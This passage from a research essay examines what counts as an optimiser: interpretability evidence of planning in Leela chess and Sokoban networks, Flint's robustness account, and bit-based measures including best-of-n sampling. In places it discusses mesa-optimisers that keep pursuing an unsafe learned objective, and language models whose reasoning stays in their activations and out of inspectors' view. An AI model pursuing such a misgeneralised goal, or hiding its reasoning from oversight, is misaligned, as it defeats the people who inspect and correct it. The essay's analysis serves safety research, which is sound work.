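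This matters for the last of the three checks, because the network's estimate of the game's result looks like an explicitly represented objective. In 97% of the lost puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. So the network contains an evaluator, but its choice of move does not reliably follow it. The full Leela engine, which does use the estimate in its search, recovers the lost solutions when it has enough time. None of these studies identifies a score inside the network that is used to choose between lines of play, so the suggestion that a chess network would have to learn something like a tree search has only partial support.

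### Planning in Sokoban networks

The evidence is more complete for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in world model or search. The network updates its internal state three times before each action.

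Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn on the board, these predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets.

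They then tried to change the network's plans. In levels designed with a short and a long route, the network normally takes the short one. They added patterns from their classifiers to its activations, marking squares on the short route as unused and pointing the first step towards the long route. When they did this at the final layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of trials. In similar levels where the network had to choose a route for a box, it pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of trials. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of the player trials and 4.1% of the box trials.

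The plans also improved when the team made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more updates before it acted. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of individual levels in which the network plans a route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design and worked out much of how it plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that corresponds to the board. They identified 59 that hold parts of the plan, such as "push the box right from this square". Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The reduction was 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3% when they did it to 37 plan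 channels chosen at random.

The network builds its plan by extending routes outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can replace it. At the square where two competing routes split, the two directions suppress each other, and the stronger one remains. To confirm this, the team cut the connections responsible for the suppression on a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

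Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser because it has candidate routes, activations that strengthen or weaken them, and a mechanism that chooses the stronger route. The objective is the doubtful part. In training, the network lost 0.1 points of reward for every step, so a score that matched this reward would be lower for longer routes, but the activations don't reflect length at all. The network usually chooses short routes because it extends every route by only a few squares at a time and so completes a short one sooner. The team used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

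Whether the network meets the definition therefore depends on how strictly we read "explicitly represented". The network represents whether a route leads to a target and whether anything blocks it. Its preference for short routes exists only in the timing of its computation, so someone looking for a stored score would miss it. It seems safe to conclude that the network searches, but the network explicitly represents only part of the objective that its behaviour serves.

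### Language models

A language model's written reasoning can contain everything an inspector needs, but it may leave out part of the process. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Any search the model does in those cases takes place in its activations.

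Researchers have tools for reading some of what these activations represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that translates a model's intermediate layers into concepts. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate translation to each group, and gives little weight to the groups that translate badly. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version did.

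Such a tool might show that a model represents two possible answers before it gives one, which would supply the candidates. An inspector would still need to show that the model scored them and that the scores decided the answer, which would take interventions like those on Leela and the Sokoban networks. Here too, a model may find an answer but not give it. Sandmann and colleagues cite work on language models in which the correct answer could be read from intermediate layers, but false examples in the prompt led later layers to override it.

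Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal. They note that published explanations of mechanisms in the large language model Claude 3.5 Haiku apply only to the prompts studied. They derive their own account of the Sokoban network from its weights and intend it to hold for every input.

### Does the internal structure matter?

An obvious objection to these definitions is that a system's internal structure matters only through its behaviour. If two systems always act in the same way, they do the same good and harm, so it is hard to see why only one of them should worry us. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this. They are ultimately concerned about a system that pushes towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to make such an objective likely, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary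 or sufficient.

They also explain why it is awkward to base a definition on behaviour alone. They define a system's behavioural objective, roughly, as the objective that an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Every system has one, because we can always invent an objective that its actual behaviour satisfies perfectly. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A behavioural definition therefore needs some way to exclude such trivial objectives.

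Their main reply concerns situations that nobody has tested. A mesa-optimiser computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so it should keep pursuing that objective when conditions change, even if doing so no longer serves the base objective. This is one form of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

The eight-outcome example shows the strength and the limit of this reply. As long as only the 40,320 arrangements can occur, the difference between the hybrid and the stored copy doesn't affect any outcome, and the objection succeeds. But if arrangement two is changed so that the path LRR leads to an outcome worth 20 instead of 3, the hybrid will take that path, and anyone who knows how it works can predict this without a test. The copy has no entry for the new arrangement, so its behaviour depends on the default its builder supplied. This difference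 can't be predicted from the past behaviour of the two systems, which was identical.

Knowledge of a network's internal structure has led to some successful predictions. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a Sokoban network trained only on boards ten squares wide. They reasoned from their account of how it extends routes that strengthening the relevant connections would keep longer routes stable. When they multiplied the strength of those connections by 1.4, the network solved a level 40 squares wide.

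A system's internal structure is a good guide to its untested behaviour only if we know how far that structure controls the output. The Sokoban researchers had traced how the network's plans led to its actions. In Leela's chess network, researchers had found a look-ahead mechanism but did not know what else could override it. Someone predicting from that mechanism alone would have expected the correct move in thousands of puzzles where the network played a different one.

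That condition is hard to meet for large models. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand networks' mechanisms, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that its priorities had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

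When a network is only partly understood, search is easier to confirm than to rule out. An inspector can confirm it by finding one mechanism that searches and tracing its effect on the output, but ruling it out requires accounting for everything in the network that could affect the output. Even in the small Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels still have no clear interpretation.

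## Definitions by robust movement towards a target

Another way to define optimisation is by where a system ends up, regardless of its internals. Flint does this in *The ground of optimization*, treating a system and its surroundings as one physical whole.

To apply this account, an observer first lists every way the parts of the whole could be arranged, which Flint calls the configuration space. The observer then chooses a small part of it as the target set and identifies the basin of attraction, a larger set of arrangements from which the whole tends to move into the target set. Finally, the observer disturbs the whole while it is running. If it still moves towards the same target set, it is an optimising system. Flint also grades optimising systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb, and how large.

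### Overwriting a number in a running program

Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of 2. At each step, it works out the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x a short way downhill.

In an illustrative run where each step subtracts 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, approaching the true value of about 1.414. Suppose someone pauses the program and changes the estimate to 2. The slope there is 16, so the next estimate is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the program repeats the same steps to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a central variable while they were running. Flint compares this one to a team of builders who would put back a few walls the next day if someone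 removed them overnight.

Flint describes the program's basin as every number the variable can hold, which is too broad. The expression is also zero at −1.414, and its slope is zero at x = 0, so an estimate of 0 never changes. In the invented run, overwriting the estimate with 3 makes the next one −1.2, and the program settles on −1.414. Overwriting it with 10 makes the estimates grow ever larger. The program is still an optimising system, but with a smaller basin than Flint describes. Flint accepts that every basin has an edge, and that a system pushed beyond it stops moving towards its target.

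### Flint's verdicts

A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone moves it or changes its speed on the way. But it is robust only to those disturbances, and a barrier across the slope would stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, since changing a single bit of the robot's code might disable the robot. Flint considers the difference between the ball and the robot to be one of degree.

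A tree also qualifies. Flint imagines a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side, with one tree in it. The target set contains every arrangement with a full-grown tree, and the basin contains every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree will have a different shape but still reach full size, and it can even regrow from the stump.

Flint uses "duality" to mean how clearly we can separate the part of a system that optimises from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, while a tree has almost none because no distinct part of it makes the rest grow. Flint doesn't think natural selection is the tree's optimiser, since it explains how trees came to exist, not how a particular tree grows.

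Daniel Filan used the bottle cap as a challenge to definitions of optimisation, since a careless definition would count it as an optimiser. Flint gives two reasons why the cap does not qualify under his definition. The target set, in which all the water is inside the bottle, is no smaller than the set of starting points from which the water ends up there. The cap also does nothing to bring back a water molecule that someone moves outside.

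Filan also asks about the liver of a person who works to make money. Without a liver the person would earn nothing, so the liver might count as an optimiser of income under Yudkowsky's improbability measure. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, but that the question of which part does the optimising may have no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan thinks that a liver does optimise, since it keeps conditions in the body steady, but that it does not optimise income.

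Switching off AlphaZero's search and leaving only its network shows how much strength the search adds, but under Flint's account it wouldn't show that the search is "the optimiser". In the same way, removing a person's liver would stop them earning money, but that wouldn't show that the liver earns it.

Flint states that a feed-forward network that recognises faces is an AI system but not an optimising system. He does not argue for this at length, but his definition suggests a reason. The network performs a fixed series of calculations, and if someone overwrites a number halfway through, no later step is designed to restore it. The same is true of a searchless chess network during a single pass. Over a whole game, however, the chess network receives the new board before every move and can win from many positions. The network, the board and the opponent can then form an optimising system whose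 target set is the positions where the network has won. How the definition applies to the chess network therefore depends on whether the observer considers one pass or a whole game.

### Pushing the five systems off course

We can apply a similar disturbance to the eight-outcome example. In arrangement one, every system except the random chooser begins by going left, towards the 8 at LLL. Suppose that after the first move, someone puts each system in the right half. With two moves remaining, each system can reach only 1, 7, 6 or 4, the best of which is the 7 at RLR.

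No system can get 8 after this push, so a target set containing only the 8 would make the test pointless. The target set here is the outcomes worth 7 or 8. The result of the push depends on whether a system checks its position after setting off, which the example has not yet specified. The results below are original calculations.

| System | Remaining moves | Outcome after the push |
|---|---|---|
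| Random chooser | any | 4.5 on average |
| Fixed path | LL | 1 |
| Full search, planning once | LL | 1 |
| Full search, planning again after each move | LR | 7 |
| Hybrid, planning once | LL | 1 |
| Hybrid, comparing from its actual position | LR | 7 |
| Stored copy, listing whole paths | LL | 1 |
| Stored table, indexed by position | LR | 7 |

Full search that plans only once fails, even though it compares all eight outcomes before it moves. It carries out the rest of its plan, LL, from the wrong place and gets the worst outcome, so the random chooser does better on average.

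The last system in the table passes without comparing anything. It uses a lookup table with an entry for each of the seven positions where a move is still to come, in each of the 40,320 arrangements. Each of the 282,240 entries is a single left or right, so the lookup table fits into about 35 kilobytes. Someone had to compare the outcomes to fill it in, but the system only looks up the entry for its current position and arrangement and makes that move.

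This disturbance therefore tests for feedback, and the result doesn't depend on whether the system searches. The same is probably true in chess. An engine starts a new search from the actual board at every move, and a searchless network also takes the actual board as its input, so both would respond if someone moved a piece during the game. They might not respond equally well, especially if the new position was unlike any in the network's training data, but both would pass a test that only checks whether they respond.

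When a language model samples several answers and selects one, the effect of a disturbance depends on when it occurs. A good evaluator will usually reject a candidate that was corrupted before the selection, but nothing in the system will correct the chosen answer if it is corrupted afterwards. If a model writes out its reasoning, a tester could insert an error into the text and check whether later steps correct it. A correction would show that the model uses feedback from its own text, but the model might be applying a learned habit of checking rather than comparing alternatives.

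### Giving a system a new target

Flint's third measure, retargetability, is whether a tiny change could make a system move just as robustly towards a different target. Changing a few numbers in the memory of a robot moving a vase is enough to make it take the vase somewhere else. No tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. The tree is an intermediate case, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells.

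This measure distinguishes the planner from the stored copy, but the push does not. The next table shows which parts of each system in the eight-outcome example would need editing to give it either of two new targets. It uses the stored copy that lists whole paths, and the figures are again original calculations.

| System | To seek the lowest value | To finish at RRR whatever its value |
|---|---|---|
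| Full search | reverse one comparison | replace the objective |
| Hybrid | reverse one comparison | replace the objective and change the first move |
| Stored copy | rewrite all 40,320 entries | change the first move and rewrite 30,240 entries |

After the first edit, full search always gets 1. The hybrid gets 1.8 on average, because it still goes left first and finds only the worst outcome on that side. This is as far from the ideal as its original average of 7.2 was from 8, so the hybrid pursues the new target as well as it pursued the old one. For the second target, editing the hybrid's objective alone achieves nothing, because its heuristic prevents it from ever going right.

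However, these counts assume that all edits are made inside the system. Someone could also retarget the stored copy by changing its input. If a small program subtracts every value from 9 before the copy looks up the arrangement, the 1 becomes an 8 and the 8 becomes a 1. The table then returns the path to the lowest value on the left in every case, with its entries unchanged. This works because the table covers every possible arrangement, including the reversed ones. Similarly, we can make a room warmer either by turning up the thermostat's dial or by making its sensor report a temperature that is too low.

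Real hybrids are probably harder to retarget than the one in the example. A small edit would make AlphaZero's search prefer losing positions, but the network would still favour moves that tend to win, and the search might seldom examine the others. The chess player that scores every legal move could pick the lowest score instead of the highest. It would then lose quickly to an ordinary opponent, but its scores are based on both sides playing to win, so it might struggle to lose to an opponent who was also trying to lose. In both systems, the heuristics contain part of the old objective, as does the rule for choosing moves.

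### A formal version in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) formally defines two of Flint's measures. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to fixed rules. It has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment, so the definitions have to specify one.

An agent is a pattern of cells p. A context c is a state of the grid around the pattern. Inserting p into c gives a starting grid, c(p). The target is a property P, defined as a set of grid states. The pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every context c in C, a grid that starts as c(p) eventually reaches a state in P. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this is true.

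Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid, and a pattern called an eater destroys the gliders that run into it. If the grid starts with only an eater and some gliders heading towards it, the eater ends up alone, just as the ball ends up at the bottom of the valley. A block, which stays where it is, corresponds to the bottle cap. A glider corresponds to a satellite, because a collision can redirect it and it does not return to its old course.

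In this version, the starting context contains all the disturbances, such as a glider that will hit the pattern after a certain number of steps. Nothing outside the grid changes it while it runs. This keeps the definition simple, although Krakovna and Kumar think there are probably some outside disturbances that no starting context can reproduce.

Their approach also bears on an objection from Vanessa Kosoy, who argues in a review of *The ground of optimization* that the clause about disturbances is redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside its basin, the system will still reach the target, by the definition of a basin. Without the clause, the definition is the standard mathematical idea of an attractor, a set of states towards which a system tends to move from many starting points.

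Full search that plans once shows when the clause matters. This system will get 7 if it is put in the right half before it plans, because it will compare the outcomes it can reach, but it will get 1 if it is pushed there after planning. An observer who records only positions will place the right-hand position in the basin, and will then learn something new from the push. If the observer also records the stored plan, they will see two configurations, one inside the basin and one outside it, and the clause will add nothing. Flint asks for the complete physical configuration, so Kosoy is right about the definition as he states it. But testers can rarely record everything in a system's memory, so for them pushing a system during its run is a separate experiment from starting it in a different place.

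Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, some small change makes the pattern robust for that goal, with the same set of contexts used for every goal. One of their examples is a pattern that implements a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine computes a given function, and changing the input on its tape changes its output. A stray glider hitting the tape could therefore also give the machine a new target, so they suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict.

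The eight-outcome example supports this suspicion, at least for damage inside the system. Reversing the comparison in full search lowers its average from 8 to 1. Changing one entry in the stored copy's table affects only one arrangement in 40,320, so it can lower the copy's average by less than 0.0002, as long as the entry still names a path on the left.

### Choosing the space and measuring its parts

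Krakovna and Kumar do not settle how to measure the size of a target, a set of contexts or a change. Their candidates include the number of states, the number of live cells and the length of the shortest program that could generate the description. Flint's definition also leaves this open. It requires a target set smaller than the basin but does not specify how to measure their sizes.

An observer can use this gap to inflate a result. In arrangement one, there are 15 positions, counting the start, the points along the way and the eight outcomes. Full search reaches an outcome worth 7 or 8 from seven of these positions, including the two target outcomes, so the basin is 3.5 times as large as the target set. Suppose the observer adds ten switches to the description that all reset to zero at the next step. The basin grows to 7,168 configurations, but the target set still has two, because it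 requires every switch to be at zero. The basin is now 3,584 times as large as the target set, although full search plays no better than before.

Requiring the observer to use the simplest adequate description, or to count only real physical parts, would exclude switches that exist only on paper, but not real ones. A computer that repeatedly sets a long row of memory cells to zero does take many starting states to one, yet most people would call that an easy task, however long the row is.

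Whether a system qualifies can also depend on the choice of target. Flint says a satellite is not an optimising system because it doesn't return to its orbit after a push, although elsewhere in the essay he gives a satellite as an example of a system that loops stably within its target set. If the target is wreckage on the ground, a satellite in low orbit qualifies, because drag from the thin air there will eventually bring it down from almost any such orbit. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, it also qualifies with its intended orbit as the target.

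Physics creates a deeper problem for Flint's requirement that we study a closed system in full physical detail. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), points out that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different detailed states of a closed system can never turn into the same state. A large basin therefore cannot shrink into a small target set if we count every detail. Flint discusses the tendency of closed systems to run down and suggests giving them an outside power source or a time limit. A time limit doesn't help with this problem, because reversibility applies from the first moment. An outside power source helps, but only because the system is then no longer closed.

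Daniel C's solution is that only part of a system can converge, and the disorder removed from this part has to be accounted for elsewhere. An agent can do this in three ways. It can release the disorder into its surroundings as heat. It can measure the part it is acting on and store the result, which fills its memory. Or it can use information it already has.

In the third way, an agent A uses information it already has about S, the part it acts on, to reduce the uncertainty about S. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty about a state in bits. The total entropy of A and S is H(A) + H(S) − I, where I is the information they share. Suppose S is equally likely to be in any of eight states, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and A's memory holds an exact copy of S's state. The total is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. If A uses its copy to reset S to a standard state, S has only one possible state, so H(S) falls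 to 0. H(A) is still 3 bits and I is now 0, so the total is still 3 bits.

Daniel C also proposes a less subjective measure of disorder, based on the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a state. This measure would not depend on an observer's beliefs about the system. It would still depend on how the observer groups physical states, and slightly on the choice of programming language, so some freedom to choose the measure remains.

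### Goals with no end state

A target set fits some goals poorly. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible has no final state to reach, and neither does someone who wants to make as much money as possible, as Flint notes in his discussion of the liver. An AI system that only had to keep a chess set in its present arrangement, and had no further goal once someone disturbed it, would have a target set as large as its basin. The algebraic solver also fits poorly, because it never has a current estimate that could approach the answer.

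One remedy is to replace the target set with a ranking of all states and look for a tendency to move up it. Flint has considered this but worries that every system would then count as an optimising system, because we could always invent a ranking that fits what the system does. Requiring the ranking to be simple might help, though he is wary of relying on that.

*Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) ranks states and assigns each a probability, so that reaching a high-ranking state counts for more if it was unlikely. Altair acknowledges the problem of invented rankings but regards it as solved. His definition also drops the sharp line between target states and all others, which makes it easier to apply to a hybrid that usually reaches a good outcome but not the best one.

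### What else counts as an optimising system

Flint's definition covers many things that are clearly not AI systems. He accepts that a galaxy with a large black hole in the middle is an optimising system, since matter tends to fall in, and that this makes his definition a poor account of agency. Kosoy thinks the missing element is learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, while a black hole does the same thing everywhere. She argues that without this distinction, a theory of optimisation risks would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions from AI.

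The eight-outcome example partly captures her distinction, because the fixed path matches full search in arrangement one but does no better than chance over all the arrangements. But every system in the example receives the arrangement at the start, so none has to find out which world it is in, and the stored copy does as well as the hybrid across all the arrangements.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair asks whether a system that optimises robustly enough must have the structure of an agent inside it. So far this is an idea without a theorem, or even a precise conjecture. A theorem would have to account for the table indexed by position, which recovers from the push and works in every arrangement without comparing anything. The table can do this only because the problem is tiny. Adding one more move would double the number of outcomes to 16 and raise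 the number of arrangements to about 21 trillion, so a theorem might have to limit how much a system can store.

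## Measures of optimisation power in bits

Flint's definition depends on whether a system converges on a target. Other definitions give a number based on how unlikely the system's result would otherwise have been. The later ones build on a measure from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

An observer finds the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, including that outcome itself. The system's optimisation power in bits is then

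−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

If half of all possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the score is 1 bit. If a quarter are, the score is 2 bits, and if only one in a million is, it is about 20 bits. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because these shares are usually tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

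The observer must supply the set of possible outcomes, a ranking of them and a probability for each, but needs no access to the system's internals. For a short list of outcomes, equal probabilities may be enough. In general, Yudkowsky uses the probabilities the outcomes would have if nothing were optimising, so the score measures how much the result would surprise someone who believed this was the case. These probabilities are the baseline, and most of the measure's difficulties come from them.

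In the eight-outcome example, the space consists of the eight paths, ranked by value, and each path has a weight of one eighth. An outcome worth 8 scores 3 bits, because only one outcome in eight is at least as good. An outcome worth 7 scores 2 bits, and outcomes worth 6 down to 1 score 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits. The next table gives each system's score in bits. All figures for the example in this section are original calculations.

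| System | Arrangement one | Arrangement two | Average over all arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 1.09 on average | 1.09 on average | 1.09 |
| Fixed path | 3.00 | 0.19 | 1.09 |
| Full search | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Hybrid | 3.00 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
| Stored copy | 3.00 | 1.42 | 2.34 |

As expected, the measure does not distinguish the hybrid from its stored copy. The fixed path averages the same as the random chooser, since every value appears at LLL equally often over all arrangements. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar general result, that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems it loses on another. Comparing more outcomes still helps. The hybrid's average depends on how many paths it compares, not on which ones, so a system that always compared a different four paths would also average 2.34 bits.

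### Why chance scores above zero

The random chooser averages 1.09 bits, even though it optimises nothing, because the worst outcome scores zero and every other outcome scores more. With a very large number of equally likely outcomes, its average rises to 1.44 bits.

To correct for this, we can subtract the average score the baseline would get. Full search then averages 1.91 bits, the hybrid and its copy 1.25, and the fixed path and the random chooser 0. Dividing by 1.91 puts the hybrid about 66% of the way from chance to full search. Individual results can now be negative. In arrangement two, the fixed path scores 0.19 − 1.09 = −0.89 after rounding, which seems right for a system that reached the second-worst outcome.

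Altair arrived at a similar correction by thinking about change over time. He calls the score of a single state "absolute optimisation". Relative optimisation is the score of a later state minus the score of an earlier one, so moving from an outcome worth 5, which scores 1 bit, to one worth 8, which scores 3 bits, counts as 2 bits, and moving back counts as −2. But some systems drift up the ranking by default. *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, the sequel to Altair's introduction, therefore defines counterfactual optimisation as the relative optimisation of one run minus the average over a set of starting conditions. Altair thinks this helps with cases such as the bottle cap.

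The correction depends heavily on which starting conditions are averaged. Every run in the eight-outcome example begins at the same point, so only the final scores matter. If the average covers runs in which the system moves at random, full search scores 3 − 1.09 = 1.91 bits, as before. If it covers only runs that contain a working full search, every run ends at 8, the average is 3 bits and full search scores 0, although it never fails. A reliable system can get a positive score only if the average includes conditions in which the system is absent or broken.

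Altair would also like to reserve the term "optimisation power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. A graph of the score over time can show more than the final score. If a system's score falls for a while and then rises above those of other systems, the system may be giving up early gains for larger later ones, which could be a sign of an agent that plans ahead.

### Requirements for a better measure

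Rankings ignore how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function does record this, by giving each outcome a number such that a higher average means a better gamble. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, looked for a measure based on utility functions, hoping to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon's theory did for information. Their measure would take the probabilities of outcomes by default, the probabilities after the system acts, and a utility function. They wanted it to meet seven requirements:

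- A gradual change in the inputs never makes the score jump.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
- The score is zero if expected utility has not changed.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- Choosing between two actions at random scores the corresponding average of their two scores.
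- The measure is "interesting and not weird", meaning that it offers insights that utility functions alone do not and is not upset by irrelevant details.

They proved that any measure satisfying the first six requirements is just expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and rescaled in some way. If we treat the values in the eight-outcome example as utilities, one such measure is (average value − 4.5) ÷ (8 − 1). It gives 0.50 for full search, 0.39 for the hybrid, and 0 for both the fixed path and the random chooser. These scores are sensible, but they add no information beyond the average values.

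The result depends on an informal judgement that a rescaled expected utility is uninteresting, although it is often called an impossibility, including in the post's full title. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow that a subtler choice of scale might still produce something useful, but they describe their theorem as moderately strong evidence against that.

Of the first six requirements, Yudkowsky's measure meets the two about rescaling and the one about random choices, but fails the other three. In MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's counterexample, three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always achieves 3. Another achieves 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2. The first action scores 0.58 bits and the second 0.79, so the action with the lower expected utility gets the higher score.

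They also tried replacing the share of probability with a share of expected utility, measured from the worst outcome. They rejected this because, they argued, an extremely bad outcome that never happens could push the score towards zero. Such an outcome in fact raises the score. In the eight-outcome example, reaching the 8 scores 2 bits under the formula, and adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises this to 2.99, close to the 3 bits of the original measure. This is still a reason to reject the formula, since an outcome with no chance of occurring should not affect the score.

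Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the requirement about random choices. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce a result at least as good. A system that disturbs the world a lot for a small gain gets credit only for the gain. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. They measure losses by the change needed to undo them.

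This measure works well for the weaker results in arrangement two, giving the hybrid 0.33 bits and the fixed path −0.78. But full search scores infinity, because the divergence as written becomes infinite when any outcome that was possible by default becomes impossible. Swapping the two probability distributions would give full search a score of 3 bits.

A reader of the post questioned whether a measure of optimisation should follow expected utility. For someone who wants only income, robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it may be harder than taking a menial job that pays more. Requiring the job to score higher puts usefulness ahead of difficulty. Both could matter for a dangerous system, and a single number would have to combine them.

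### How many bits search adds to a policy

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n independent answers and an evaluator picks the best one. Changing n is an easy way to vary the amount of search in a hybrid system. The model's policy is the heuristic part, and a single answer from it is a natural baseline. Two reasonable ways of counting the bits of optimisation power give different totals.

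One way to measure optimisation power is to apply Yudkowsky's measure, weighting each answer by the policy's probability of producing it. Suppose the evaluator's scores vary continuously, so that no two answers tie. For a single answer drawn from the policy, the share of the policy's answers that are at least as good is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Minus the natural logarithm of that share then follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the best of n answers corresponds to the largest of n exponential variables. Mroueh (2024) also uses this reduction in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

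The average of that largest value is easy to find by thinking of n light bulbs, each with an exponentially distributed lifetime that averages one year. The first bulb fails after an average of 1/n years, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last one, which survives a further year alone. The average score is therefore the harmonic number

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, each worth 1.44 bits. For 16 answers this comes to 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits. A single answer scores 1.44 bits.

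The other way is to measure how much the selection changes the probabilities of the model's answers, again using Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an answer beats a fraction u of the policy's answers, best-of-n makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns, which works out at

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For 16 answers, that is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

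Part of the gap between 4.88 and 2.65 bits comes from the zero point. With n = 1 there is no selection, so the divergence is zero, but the rank-based score is already 1.44. Subtracting this chance score leaves 3.43 bits. The remaining difference of 0.79 bits arises because the divergence limits how much one answer can contribute. No answer can become more than 16 times as likely, so the limit is 4 bits. The rank-based score has no upper limit, and an exceptionally good answer can score 10 or 15 bits. When n is large, each doubling adds nearly 1 bit to either measure, so both give extra search about the same value even though their totals differ.

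*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the divergence formula, which researchers have often treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the number of possible answers is finite. In the paper's simplest example, two answers are equally likely. Selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula's value keeps growing with the number of samples. Mroueh proved that the formula is exact if the scores vary continuously and each answer has a different score.

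Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probabilities for a finite list, so we can apply best-of-n to the random chooser in the eight-outcome example. The chooser samples n paths, with repeats allowed, and takes the best. All figures are in bits.

| Samples | Divergence, formula | Divergence, eight outcomes | Rank-based score, continuous | Rank-based score, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
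| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 2.42 | 4.88 | 2.88 |
| 64 | 4.58 | 3.00 | 6.84 | 3.00 |

Once the system almost always finds the 8, both exact scores level off at 3 bits, however many more samples it takes. Sampling four paths scores less than the hybrid's 2.34 bits because samples can repeat a path, whereas the hybrid compares four different ones.

The formula should be accurate for long text, where the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is small if n² times the probability of the most likely answer is well below 1. Ties between scores also matter. If an evaluator marks programs only as right or wrong, and the model solves a problem half the time, selection can add at most 1 bit of divergence. If the model solves it once in a thousand attempts, a correct program scores about 10 bits. How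 much search can add therefore depends on how good the heuristic already is at that problem.

Bits do not translate directly into better answers either. With continuous scores, the best of n samples beats a fresh sample from the policy with probability n/(n + 1), or 94% for n = 16. Mroueh shows that, for scores that follow a bell curve, the average score improves by at most √(2 × divergence in nats) standard deviations. The limit is 1.92 standard deviations for 16 samples. Doubling it requires four times the divergence, or about 4,200 samples. Even then, the score could rise without the answer improving if the evaluator is flawed.

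### Changing the baseline

Using the policy as the baseline leaves out everything the policy contributes. Suppose a question has exactly one acceptable answer, a particular string of 20 letters and spaces. A correct answer scores 95 bits compared with random typing. If the model's policy gives that answer half the time, it scores only 1 bit compared with the policy. So search can add very little to a model that has already learned the answer, even though the complete system's result is extremely improbable under random typing.

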